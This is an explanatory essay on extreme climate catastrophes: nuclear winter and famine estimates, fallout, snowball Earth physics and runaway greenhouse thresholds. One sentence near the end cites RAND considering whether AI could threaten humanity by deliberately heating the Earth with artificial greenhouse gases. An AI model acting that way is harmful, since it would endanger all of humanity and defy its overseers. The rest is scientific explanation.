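How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. At lower altitudes, rain washes it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere has no rain, and black soot there absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises further. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) describes this happening after a 2017 forest fire in British Columbia, when smoke climbed from about 12 km to above 20 km within a few weeks. But recent large forest fires have sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes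 of soot, far less than the 5 million tonnes in the smallest nuclear war that researchers usually model.

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly a product of five quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × share of burned fuel that turns into soot × share of the soot that rises high enough

If each of the five quantities were half or twice its best estimate, and all the errors went the same way, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be a factor of about 5. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how uncertainty can accumulate along the whole chain, as the National Academies committee found it does. The committee considered fires and their emissions one of the weakest links. Nobody knows, for example, how well rubble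 burns or how much fuel there is in different kinds of city.

The main scientific dispute is about a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock, Oman and colleagues found that such a war would cause years of significant cooling and reduced rainfall. They reasoned that modern cities contain a lot of fuel and that the strong subtropical sun would heat the smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills and colleagues modelled the same war with 5 million tonnes of soot. In their simulation, the soot in the stratosphere took 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount.

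Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, then simulated the fires themselves in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They first placed 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 km up and got a change in climate similar to the earlier results. But their simulated fires produced only 3.7 million tonnes, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather soon removed it. None of these simulations produced a nuclear winter, and significant effects on global temperature ended within five years. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about the fires. A comparison of their work, *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), also traces their opposite conclusions to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

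Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had used too little fuel, modelling dense South Asian cities on a suburb of Atlanta. They also thought the simulated winds were too strong for a firestorm, in which many fires merge and drive a powerful column of hot air upwards. They added that the simulation was too short and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in a rising plume.

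In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos team reported further simulations with a range of fuel loads. They said that their surface wind, 2.4 metres per second, was below the firestorm threshold, and that a short simulation was enough because most of the soot that can rise does so early. They agreed that the heat from condensation needed more research and that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete.

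Historical evidence supports both sides. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 caused a firestorm, but the more powerful one dropped on Nagasaki did not. Both cities had far more wooden buildings than most large cities do today.

A team at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got a result between the two. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) combined a model of individual fire plumes with a model of the global atmosphere. The soot affected the climate for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. ZME Science reports that temperatures fell by 1 to 1.5 °C if dense urban areas burned, but hardly at all if the fires were in suburbs. This supports Robock's group on the importance of fuel, but suggests they overestimated how long the effects would last.

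Ross attributes the split partly to where the scientists work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at weapons laboratories have doubted them. He argues that the threat of a first strike is less credible if a successful strike would starve the attacker too, and that the laboratories have an interest in keeping the threat credible. This may explain which questions researchers choose to ask, but it isn't evidence about how high the soot would rise.

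Few people have checked either side's work. Outside researchers cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code, and a small number of overlapping teams produced most of the severe results, often from the same simulations. The National Academies committee wants several groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A United Nations scientific panel should also report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027, in what would be the UN's first such study since 1988.

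The dispute is about 100 small bombs, so none of this settles what would happen after a war between the United States and Russia. Larger weapons ignite wider areas and make firestorms more likely. One analyst who has reviewed the dispute expects that a full-scale war between Russia and NATO would produce 20 to 50 million tonnes of soot if both attacked many cities. That is well below the usual worst case of 150 million tonnes but could still be catastrophic for farming.

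### How cold would it get, and for how long?

Researchers broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the surface sharply. Coupe and colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. For the first six months, the ground received only 30–40% of its normal sunlight. A year after the war, the global average temperature was 9.5 °C lower. By comparison, the last ice age was about 5 °C colder than today. Summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

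The soot particles in this simulation stuck together, and the larger clumps fell faster. Soot in the stratosphere dropped to 37% of its starting amount in 3.5 years, compared with 4.6 years in a simulation that Robock's group published in 2007. After ten years, less than 2 million tonnes remained, compared with 19 million in the older simulation. Mills and colleagues kept their particles at a fixed size, so their soot may have stayed up for too long. Clumping shortened the winter, but from the second year to the fifth, the new simulation was 1 to 2 °C colder than the old one.

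Oceans hold a lot of heat, so they cool and rewarm slowly. In Coupe and colleagues' simulation, sunlight returned to normal after about ten years, but the planet stayed 0.5 to 1 °C cooler for up to 15 years after the war, partly because sea ice had spread. The National Academies committee thinks ocean cooling might last for decades. It also mentions that extra snow and ice could reflect enough sunlight to cause a lasting ice age, though the planet would be far from completely frozen. Most simulations stop after 15 or 20 years, so they don't cover what happens later.

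Smaller wars would have milder effects but could still affect countries far from the fighting. In a simulation described in the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year. Temperatures dropped by around 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States, and the climate effects lasted about six years.

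### How many people would starve?

In 2022, a team that included all three of Coupe's co-authors combined climate simulations with models of crops and fisheries. In the simulations, 5 million tonnes of soot reduced the calories from major crops by an average of 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than in any year since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, calories from these crops fell by about 90% three to four years after the war. Wild-caught sea fish could not make up the difference because they provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

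The table gives the team's estimates of how many people the explosions would kill and how many would have no food by the end of the second year. The team used 2010 populations, which totaled 6.7 billion in the countries it covered.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads and yield | Deaths from the explosions | People without food | Share without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
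| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The last row is the source of the often-quoted estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. The other rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the two largest are the source of the estimate that such a war could kill more than 2 billion. These two cases look too big for today's arsenals. India and Pakistan had a combined total of about 350 warheads in January 2025, fewer than the 500 in the largest case, and most of their weapons probably yield well under 100 kilotons.

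The famine estimates also assume that international trade in food stops and that people have eaten all stored food by the end of the first year. They assume each country then feeds as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and gives everyone else nothing. Half of the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people, but farmers do not switch crops or move to warmer land. With more trade and adaptation, fewer people would die. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world would have enough food for everyone if people ate all the grain normally fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared it equally across the world.

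Other omissions make the estimates too low. The crop model did not include killing frosts, the loss of pollinating insects or damage from ultraviolet light. It also assumed that farmers still had fuel and fertiliser, although a large war would destroy many of the factories that make them. Some researchers estimate that shortages of fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, with part of that loss adding to the losses from cold.

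The effects would vary greatly between countries. In the simulation with 150 million tonnes of soot, the food available in China, Russia and the United States fell by about 99%. Australia still had enough food, because its wheat harvest fell only slightly or grew. New Zealand also did better than most countries. The researchers warned that both would probably receive many refugees.

### Ozone loss and fallout

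Soot also damages the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Nitrogen oxides from the explosions destroy more. Mills and colleagues calculated that 5 million tonnes of soot would remove 20–50% of the ozone over populated areas. After a larger war, thick smoke would at first block ultraviolet light, so people and crops would be most exposed as the air cleared. The extra food lost to ultraviolet light seems to matter mainly in the most severe wars. The National Academies committee cautions that existing ozone studies do not properly represent the organic compounds in smoke.

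Fallout is radioactive material that falls to the ground after a nuclear explosion. Bombs that explode near the surface produce the most, because they draw soil and debris into the fireball. Much of this fallout lands within a day, and its radiation then weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate t hours after the explosion is proportional to t^(−1.2), so it drops about tenfold each time t increases sevenfold. A place with a dose rate of 1,000 units after one hour would have about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks.

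People who stayed in a good shelter for those weeks would avoid most of the radiation, though some radioactive materials would contaminate soil and water for much longer. Contamination would be worst near the targets and downwind of them. All four of the National Academies scenarios are set in the Northern Hemisphere, so most fallout would land there. Fallout could kill huge numbers of people, but it is unlikely to kill everyone.

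### Could people grow food in a nuclear winter?

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation, studies resilient foods, which people could still produce if ordinary harvests failed. Farmers could move cold-tolerant crops towards the tropics or grow food in simple greenhouses. Coastal communities could farm seaweed. Factories could make sugar from wood and other plant fibre, or grow protein-rich microbes on methane or hydrogen. These factories would need machinery, electricity and skilled workers, but little or no sunlight.

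Research by ALLFED and others suggests that rapid adaptation and continued trade could prevent many, and perhaps all, famine deaths after a severe nuclear winter. This would be technically possible, but it would require cooperation that a nuclear war would make much harder. Several governments banned rice exports during the 2007–2008 food crisis, when the shortage was tiny by comparison. Poor countries would be especially exposed if trade stopped, because many could not quickly build their own factories or greenhouses.

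How well crops would grow is also uncertain, because crop models have not been calibrated for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Researchers have therefore started growing crops in chambers that imitate those conditions. The world stores only enough food for about nine months, so new farms and factories would have to produce a great deal before the stores ran out. Most of this work would have to be done in the coldest and darkest years.

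### Why some people would probably survive

Even in the worst row of the table, the explosions kill 360 million people and 5.3 billion are left without food, so roughly a billion of the original 6.7 billion survive. Rodriguez estimated that extinction becomes more likely than survival when somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left. To reduce a billion people to 80,000, some other cause would have to kill more than 99.99% of them.

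Stored food makes total starvation even less likely. A nine-month supply for 8 billion people is enough to feed 6 billion people for a year. If some groups kept a thousandth of it, they could feed 600,000 people for ten years, by which time most of the soot would be gone. They would have to store the food well and defend it from hungry neighbours, but the supplies are spread over many countries, and only a few groups would need to succeed.

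Survival would be easiest far from the targets, especially on islands and coasts in the Southern Hemisphere, where the sea would moderate the cold. Soot would still reach these places, and in Coupe and colleagues' simulation it began drifting into the Southern Hemisphere after two weeks. But the famine estimates for Australia suggest that entire countries could continue some ordinary farming.

Coupe and colleagues cite simulations in which the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago put tens of billions of tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, at least a hundred times as much as the worst nuclear war in the table. Light fell below the level that ocean plants need for photosynthesis, yet some mammals and birds survived.

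### How survivors might still fail

The cold after a nuclear war would probably not prevent recovery on its own, because it would ease within a decade or two, while rebuilding industry could take centuries.

Countries spared by the war could still lose their industry afterwards. New Zealand, for example, might grow enough food but imports much of its fuel and medicine. Across the Northern Hemisphere, long blackouts would stop pumps and refrigerators, and deep frost could burst water pipes. These failures could turn a survivable food shortage into a much deadlier collapse. They would also scatter or kill the people who knew how to run complex machinery.

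Another danger is a second catastrophe while the population is small. If the warring countries fired only half their warheads, survivors could have thousands left to use in fights over the remaining food. That threat would fade if industry disappeared, since many modern warheads need regular supplies of tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every 12 years. Engineered diseases could be worse, because they might spread to the remote groups that had escaped the cold.

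Lasting ecological damage is harder to assess. Some researchers expect a severe nuclear winter to cause a mass extinction of other species, and some ocean modelling suggests that the seas could settle into a new and possibly stable state (a climate attractor in the strict sense). Nothing so far indicates that this state would make farming impossible everywhere.

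## Could the Earth freeze over completely?

The Earth has frozen over at least twice, most recently about 639 million years ago, and each time it stayed frozen for millions of years. In this climate, which geologists call a snowball Earth, ice covers all or nearly all of the planet, including the tropical oceans. A snowball Earth keeps itself cold and can long outlast whatever caused it, whereas a nuclear winter ends when the soot falls out of the air.

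### Two climates under the same Sun

Albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Open sea reflects less than a tenth, while fresh snow on ice reflects about 80%. If the planet cools a little, ice spreads, the surface reflects more sunlight and the planet cools further. This ice-albedo feedback also works in reverse when ice melts. A second feedback opposes it, because a colder surface radiates less heat to space. According to *Global Stability Properties of the Climate* (2019), the competition between these feedbacks makes two stable climates possible.

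Mikhail Budyko and William Sellers each worked this out in 1969, using simple models of the heat the Earth gains and loses. Averaged over day and night and the whole globe, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the planet. North, Cahalan and Coakley (1981), in *Energy Balance Climate Models*, fitted a formula to the heat that the Northern Hemisphere radiates to space: 203.3 + 2.09T watts per square metre, where T is the surface temperature in °C. Rounding the coefficients, the Earth's temperature is steady when

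340 × (1 − albedo) = 203 + 2.1T

With an albedo of 0.3, roughly today's, the Earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre and emits as much energy as it absorbs at about 17 °C. With an albedo of 0.6, roughly that of an ice-covered planet, it absorbs 136 watts and the balance is at about −32 °C. Both temperatures are consistent with the albedos that produce them, because at 17 °C most of the surface is free of ice, which keeps the albedo low, while at −32 °C the ice doesn't melt and the albedo stays high. North and colleagues used slightly weaker sunlight and a slightly higher albedo for ice, and got 15 °C and −36 °C.

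The frozen figure is probably too warm, because the formula comes from measurements of today's climate. *The supercontinent cycle and Earth's long-term climate* gives an estimate of about −50 °C.

An unstable climate lies between the two stable ones. Suppose the albedo is 0.3 whenever the average temperature is above 10 °C, 0.6 whenever it is below −20 °C, and changes evenly in between. The planet then has a third balance at about −1 °C. If it warms by one degree from there, it absorbs 3.4 watts per square metre more but loses only 2.1 more, so it keeps warming until it reaches 17 °C. If it cools by one degree, it keeps cooling until it reaches −32 °C. In this example, −1 °C is the border between the two basins of attraction. North and colleagues found a similar balance with ice on about 30% of the planet. Small ice caps like today's can be stable, and according to *Stochastic Snowball States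 in Planetary Climate* (2026), a partly frozen planet becomes unstable only beyond some threshold.

The example also produces hysteresis, which means that the state of a system depends on its past as well as on present conditions. If sunlight drops below 94% of today's level, the planet freezes. The ice would retreat only if sunlight then rose to about 118% of today's level, so returning to 100% would not thaw the planet. Between those limits, the Earth could be either warm or frozen.

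Marotzke and Botzet (2007), in *Present-day and ice-covered equilibrium states in a comprehensive climate model*, found the same behaviour in a detailed simulation of the atmosphere and oceans. They cut sunlight almost to zero, and ice covered the whole planet within 15 years. When they restored today's sunlight, the planet stayed frozen. Ten times today's carbon dioxide did not break up the ice, but a hundred times did. The simple balance gives nearly the same answer, although it is too crude for such close agreement to be expected. Warming the frozen planet to −20 °C would require cutting its heat loss by 25 watts per square metre. Each doubling of carbon dioxide reduces the loss by roughly 3.7 watts, so thawing would take nearly seven doublings, or about a hundredfold increase.

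### The evidence that it has happened

*Snowball Earth climate dynamics and Cryogenian geology-geobiology* (Hoffman, Abbot and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that ice sheets reached sea level at every latitude during two long glaciations, the Sturtian and the Marinoan. Glaciers leave distinctive deposits of mixed rubble, and magnetic minerals in rocks record how far from the equator the rocks formed. At least one earlier glaciation of this kind occurred more than 2 billion years ago.

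Some geologists used to think these deposits showed that the whole planet had been cold. Others thought that continents had drifted through cold regions one after another, leaving deposits of different ages. Radioactive dating has largely settled the question by showing that each glaciation ended at the same time on several continents, as the theory of a self-sustaining global freeze predicts. The theory also predicts very high carbon dioxide at the end, and chemical evidence from the end of the Marinoan suggests about a hundred times today's level.

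Tasistro-Hart, Macdonald and colleagues (2025), in *Four-million-year Marinoan snowball shows multiple routes to deglaciation*, estimate that the Sturtian lasted 56 million years and the Marinoan about 4 million. Earlier dating had allowed 4 to 16 million years for the Marinoan. Some researchers had doubted that it was a true snowball, because layers in its deposits seemed to come from ice sheets that grew and shrank with changes in the Earth's orbit, as they have in recent ice ages. The team traced more than 400 layers in drone photographs of a ridge in Namibia and found only about 6 metres of relief. Ice sheets responding to the orbit should have left dozens to hundreds of metres as they advanced and retreated. The low relief suggests a stable ice edge, though the evidence comes from 750 metres of rock in one place.

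Researchers still disagree about whether some tropical water stayed open. Some models produce a stable "slushball" with a small ice-free area in the tropics, while in others the ocean always freezes completely once the ice has spread far enough.

### How the ice melted, and why people could not wait for it

Carbon dioxide from volcanoes ended both glaciations. Normally, rain washes the gas out of the air, and the gas then reacts with rock in a process called weathering. On a frozen planet there is almost no rain and weathering on land nearly stops, but volcanoes keep erupting. Hoffman and colleagues cite estimates that the ice would start to melt once carbon dioxide made up between 1% and 10% of the air. They also quote a 1981 calculation that volcanoes, at their present rate, would take 20 million years to release carbon dioxide weighing about as much as today's atmosphere. At that rate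 the gas would reach 1–10% in 200,000 to 2 million years if all of it stayed in the air.

The actual glaciations lasted longer, and the Sturtian much longer. Reactions between seawater and the seafloor may have removed much of the carbon dioxide. Tasistro-Hart and colleagues suggest that during the Marinoan, ice may have sealed the ocean completely and kept the gas out, or some chance event may have darkened the ice so that it melted at a lower carbon dioxide concentration.

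Once the tropical ocean began to open, ice-albedo feedback worked in reverse, and the ice retreated towards the poles in about 2,000 years. The carbon dioxide was still in the air, so the Earth went from extreme cold to extreme heat, and weathering took around 10 million years to lower the concentration again.

Life survived both glaciations. The ocean stayed liquid under the ice, warmed from below by the Earth's interior. Dust gathered on the ice near the equator and formed pools of meltwater where photosynthetic bacteria and some more complex organisms could live. Animals emerged around the time of these glaciations.

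Humans would have much worse prospects. A frozen planet would have almost no rain and no ordinary harvests. In a 2026 simulation of a modern snowball, parts of the northern continents still rose above freezing in summer, but the model kept the land as bare soil and excluded the growth of new ice sheets. A few people might live for a time on factory-made food, as they might after a nuclear war. To outlast even the shorter glaciation, they would have to keep the factories running for 4 million years, more than ten times as long as our species has existed.

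Whether a snowball Earth is an attractor depends on the timescale. If carbon dioxide stays fixed, the frozen climate is a true attractor. Over millions of years, however, volcanoes raise carbon dioxide until that attractor disappears and the planet thaws. The harm to humanity would almost certainly be irreversible.

A freeze might have lasted forever if the planet had become so cold that carbon dioxide itself froze at the poles and sank into the ice, where it could not warm the air. Hoffman and colleagues think the Sturtian and Marinoan freezes came nowhere near this, but find it harder to rule out for the episode more than 2 billion years ago, when the Sun was about 10% dimmer still.

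### How much dimming would freeze the modern Earth?

*The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth* (Voigt and Marotzke, 2009) reports experiments that reduced sunlight by different amounts in a detailed climate model with today's continents and preindustrial carbon dioxide. *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (Obase, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with another model. The table shows how long the oceans took to freeze over.

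| Sunlight compared with today | Voigt and Marotzke | Obase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 14 years | Not tested |
| 50% | 37 years | Not tested |
| 75% | 109 years | Not tested |
| 87% | 285 years | Not tested |
| 91% | 480 years | 430 years |
| 94% | Not frozen after 1,000 years | 1,330 years |
| 96% | Not tested | Not frozen after 2,000 years |

Earlier studies put the threshold for the modern Earth between 89.5% and 92% of today's sunlight. Obase and colleagues' model is more sensitive, apparently because its ice-albedo feedback is stronger, and its sea ice was still slowly expanding at 96% when the run ended. But even in this model, a dimming of 6% must last more than a thousand years to freeze the Earth over.

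Freezing takes so long because the oceans store a great deal of heat. As surface water cools it sinks, and warmer water rises to replace it, so nearly the whole depth of the ocean must cool before ice can cover it. The last stage is much faster. In Voigt and Marotzke's model, with sunlight at 91% of today's level, the first half of the ocean took 431 years to freeze and the second half only 45. Cold air also holds less water vapour, a greenhouse gas, so more of the surface's heat escapes to space. In the model, that share rose from 60% to 86% during the freeze.

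The modern Earth could also recover from a nearly complete freeze. Voigt and Marotzke tested this in a model by restoring full sunlight when ice covered most of the ocean. When the ice covered 82% of the ocean, it melted. At 88%, it melted in one simulation and spread over the remaining water in another. In their model, then, sunlight has to stay dimmed until almost all the open water has frozen for the freeze to become unstoppable. A common rule of thumb puts that point much earlier, when ice comes within about 30° of the equator.

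### What could cause a freeze now?

An asteroid impact is the best-studied sudden trigger. In *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth*, Fu, Abbot and colleagues (2024) simulated an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. That impact threw sulphur high into the atmosphere and blocked sunlight for years. They added 200 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide to each of five starting climates.

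| Starting climate | Average temperature before impact | Sea ice before impact | Did it freeze over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preindustrial | 15.1 °C | 5.5% | No |
| Last ice age, 21,000 years ago | 8.3 °C | 10.4% | Yes, in the ninth year |
| Four times preindustrial carbon dioxide | 30.5 °C | 0% | No |
| 720 million years ago, warmer version | 17.2 °C | 5.7% | No |
| 720 million years ago, colder version | 3.9 °C | 27.1% | Yes, in the eighth year |

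In the preindustrial climate, sea ice cover peaked at 20% after about a decade and then retreated. With ten times as much sulphur dioxide, it peaked just above 40% and still retreated. Studies in 2002 with simpler models had concluded that a large impact could freeze the present-day Earth. The difference between starting climates again comes mainly from the ocean. The ice-age ocean was so cold that almost all of it reached freezing point while the sky was dark, but the preindustrial ocean kept heat at depth.

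Fu and colleagues estimate that an asteroid more than 5 km across hits the Earth about every 40 million years, and that only 13% of the surface has rock that would release enough cooling material. Even during an ice age, the chance of an asteroid that size hitting such rock would therefore be about 1 in 3 million per century. Today's climate is warmer than the preindustrial one, which did not freeze over completely in the simulated impacts. Science News' *How hot can Earth get?* puts the warming so far at 1.47 °C and reports that people have at least delayed the next glacial period and may have cancelled it.

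A nuclear war would not darken the Earth for nearly long enough to freeze it over. In Voigt and Marotzke's model, the oceans took 26 years to freeze at a constant 38% of today's sunlight, while the war that Coupe and colleagues simulated kept the ground that dark for only about six months. The comparison is rough, since soot warms the upper air and a dimmer Sun would not, but the simulation by Coupe and colleagues did not end in a global freeze either. The lasting ice age that the National Academies committee mentioned would bring the Earth closer to freezing over, but a complete freeze would probably still require a second, much larger shock. When Fu and colleagues applied a smaller shock of 6.6 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide to their ice-age climate, ice reached 40% of the ocean and then retreated.

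Volcanic eruptions also cool the planet by blocking sunlight, but the droplets they produce soon fall out of the air. Overcoming the heat in the deep ocean would take decades or centuries of back-to-back eruptions on the scale of Toba, the Indonesian supervolcano. *Emplacement of the Franklin large igneous province* dates huge eruptions in what is now northern Canada to 0.9 to 1.6 million years before the Sturtian glaciation. That is too early for their sulphur to have set off the glaciation, as an earlier theory held. Weathering of the fresh lava, which slowly removed carbon dioxide from the air, fits the dates better.

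A deliberate attempt to cool the planet could go wrong too. In the most discussed form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. Cancelling the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would mean reflecting about 1.6% of sunlight. In the models, the Earth freezes only if sunlight is dimmed by 6–9%, four to six times as much, for at least four centuries. Someone would have to keep replacing the particles while harvests failed and sea ice spread. A programme that large could cause famine long before it came close to freezing the Earth. Freezing the planet by removing carbon dioxide would be no easier. In Voigt and Marotzke's simulation, the modern Earth took 240 years to freeze even with 99.9% of the preindustrial carbon dioxide removed.

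The slow natural causes of a global freeze are weaker than they once were. During the Marinoan glaciation, the Sun was about 6% dimmer than now and the continents lay mostly in the tropics, where bare land reflected more sunlight than sea. Voigt, Abbot and colleagues found that with those continents and preindustrial carbon dioxide, the Earth would freeze at 95.5–96% of today's sunlight, so under the dimmer Sun it needed extra greenhouse gas to stay thawed. Mills, Scotese and colleagues (2017), in *Elevated CO2 degassing rates prevented the return of Snowball Earth*, add that volcanoes were releasing unusually little carbon dioxide then. The rate roughly doubled afterwards, which may be why no snowball has occurred in the past 500 million years.

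A complete freeze is extremely unlikely today. No known natural event or plausible human action would dim sunlight enough, for long enough, to cause one, and rising carbon dioxide is moving the climate away from the threshold.

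## Could the Earth become too hot for people to survive?

The Sun will eventually make the Earth too hot for people, but probably not for about a billion years. Greenhouse gases could make large regions dangerous much sooner, though they are unlikely to make the whole planet uninhabitable. Public debate often confuses four hot climates that differ greatly in temperature and in what keeps them hot.

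| Climate | Average surface temperature | What keeps it hot | The oceans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe warming | Up to about 14 °C above preindustrial by 2300 in the worst projections | Greenhouse gases from human activity | Remain, with higher sea levels |
| Hothouse Earth | Uncertain, perhaps 4 °C or more above preindustrial | The Earth's own feedbacks | Remain, many metres higher |
| Moist greenhouse | About 50 °C or more | Strong heating and very humid air | Slowly lose water to space |
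| Runaway greenhouse | Over 1,000 °C | More absorbed sunlight than a steam atmosphere can shed | Evaporate completely |

Only the first of these appears in ordinary climate projections. *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, a February 2026 commentary by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, projects about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current commitments. Its median projections for 2300 are 1.5 °C with low emissions, 3.3 °C with intermediate emissions and 9.6 °C (range 6.6 to 14.1 °C) with very high emissions.

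### The radiation limit

A warmer surface normally gives off more heat, which stops the warming. In today's climate, much of that heat escapes directly to space at infrared wavelengths that water vapour absorbs only weakly. But warmer air holds more vapour, and in a very hot, wet atmosphere the vapour blocks these wavelengths too. Heat then reaches space only from a layer high in the atmosphere.

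*The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains why an atmosphere made almost entirely of steam limits how much heat the planet can lose to space. In such an atmosphere, the physics of condensing water determines the temperature at each pressure. If the surface warms, more of the ocean evaporates, but this in effect adds steam at the bottom of the atmosphere. The layer that emits heat to space stays at the same temperature, so it emits no more than before.

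Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, calculated this ceiling on outgoing radiation as 282 watts per square metre, however hot the ground is. An ideal radiator at −8 °C would emit the same amount. Earlier calculations had given 310 watts, and *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) puts the range of published values at 280 to 310. The Earth currently absorbs about 239 watts.

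A planet that absorbed more energy than the limit would keep heating up. Steam from its oceans would increase the air pressure and so raise the boiling point above 100 °C. Liquid water could last until 374 °C, the temperature at which liquid and vapour stop being distinct. The heating would stop only at about 1,100 to 1,300 °C, when the planet would be hot enough to emit a lot of energy at shorter wavelengths that steam lets through. Venus probably went through a runaway of this kind and then lost its water to space.

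### Could carbon dioxide cause a runaway?

Carbon dioxide makes it harder for heat to escape, so the surface warms until the planet again emits as much energy as it absorbs. That amount is still only about 239 watts per square metre, well below the limit, so Goldblatt and Watson conclude that carbon dioxide alone should not cause a runaway. They cite older calculations in which even a pure carbon dioxide atmosphere with a hundred times the mass of today's did not cause one.

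The other way the Earth could reach the limit is by absorbing more sunlight. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that the share of sunlight it reflects would have to fall from 30% to 16%, which would add about 45 watts per square metre. Turning all land into dark ocean would add 5 watts and removing every low cloud would add 25, so both changes together would not be enough.

The 2013 calculation made this argument less secure. Steam absorbs sunlight as well as heat, and Goldblatt and colleagues found that a cloudless steam atmosphere would absorb 294 watts under today's Sun, compared with 222 in an earlier study. Since 294 is more than 282, a runaway climate could sustain itself at the Earth's present distance from the Sun. The Earth might therefore have a third attractor, besides the temperate climate and the snowball. Carbon dioxide could in theory push the planet towards it by making the air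 hot and wet enough to absorb the extra sunlight.

In these calculations, a range of temperatures somewhat above today's separates the temperate climate from the steam climate. Within that range, the Earth would emit more energy than it absorbed and so cool back down. With preindustrial greenhouse gases, the surplus of emitted energy reaches 24 watts per square metre. It falls to 18 watts in a high-emissions scenario for 2100, to 8 watts in a scenario of extreme human emissions, and to zero at 30,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, about 70 times the level in 2024.

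Clouds could make this margin larger or smaller. Today they reflect about 50 watts of sunlight per square metre and trap about 26 watts of heat, so on balance they cool the planet. Low clouds mainly reflect sunlight and high clouds mainly trap heat, so the Earth would absorb more and emit less if warming thinned the low clouds and thickened the high ones. Goldblatt and colleagues used a model of a single column of air, which cannot simulate how clouds would respond.

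Their best evidence that people will not trigger a runaway greenhouse is the Eocene, about 50 million years ago. The air then contained a few thousand ppm of carbon dioxide and the planet was about 10 °C warmer than now, yet no runaway followed. The comparison is not exact, because the Sun was 1% dimmer. The carbon dioxide needed to thaw a frozen-over "snowball" Earth is more worrying. Past thaws happened under a weaker Sun, and the team suggests that the next one might lead straight to a runaway.

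Other gases could matter more than carbon dioxide if they absorbed the wavelengths that water vapour lets through. Ammonia is one of the strongest absorbers at these wavelengths, but in the team's tests, making it 1% of the atmosphere lowered the limit by only 6 watts. RAND, a research organisation, has considered whether AI could threaten humanity by deliberately heating the Earth with artificial greenhouse gases, which is a different danger from ordinary emissions.

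### What three-dimensional models add

Models of the whole globe can include dry regions as well as wet ones. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, gradually brightened the Sun in such a model. The runaway began when average incoming sunlight rose from 341 to about 375 watts per square metre, an increase of 10%. (These figures include sunlight that the planet reflects, so they are higher than the limit on emitted heat.)

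Dry air over the subtropics delayed the runaway in the simulation. Air rises near the equator, loses its moisture as rain and sinks over the subtropics. This dry air lets heat escape from lower, warmer levels, so these regions emit more than 282 watts per square metre. Clouds hastened the runaway because they formed higher up as the planet warmed, which strengthened their greenhouse effect relative to the cooling from the sunlight they reflected.

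*First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023) followed a similar model past the start of the runaway to the hot climate at the end. Clouds cooled the planet overall the whole time the water was evaporating. This need not contradict Leconte and colleagues, since clouds can have a net cooling effect even as that effect weakens and allows more warming.

Estimates of the threshold also depend on where the water is. *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018) uses a third model and puts the threshold at about 130% of today's sunlight for a planet with water everywhere and up to 180% for a mostly dry one. *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds* (2018) gives about 105% for an Earth-like atmosphere saturated with vapour, with an uncertainty of 10%. The estimates differ widely, but Leconte and colleagues' threshold of 10% more sunlight than today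 is a reasonable cautious figure for a planet with dry regions like the Earth's.

The Sun will pass that threshold because it brightens as it ages. It is already about 30% brighter than when it began steadily burning hydrogen. Leconte and colleagues expect no runaway for at least 1 billion years, and Goldblatt and colleagues estimate 1.5 billion if water vapour is the only greenhouse gas. Complex life may disappear earlier for other reasons.

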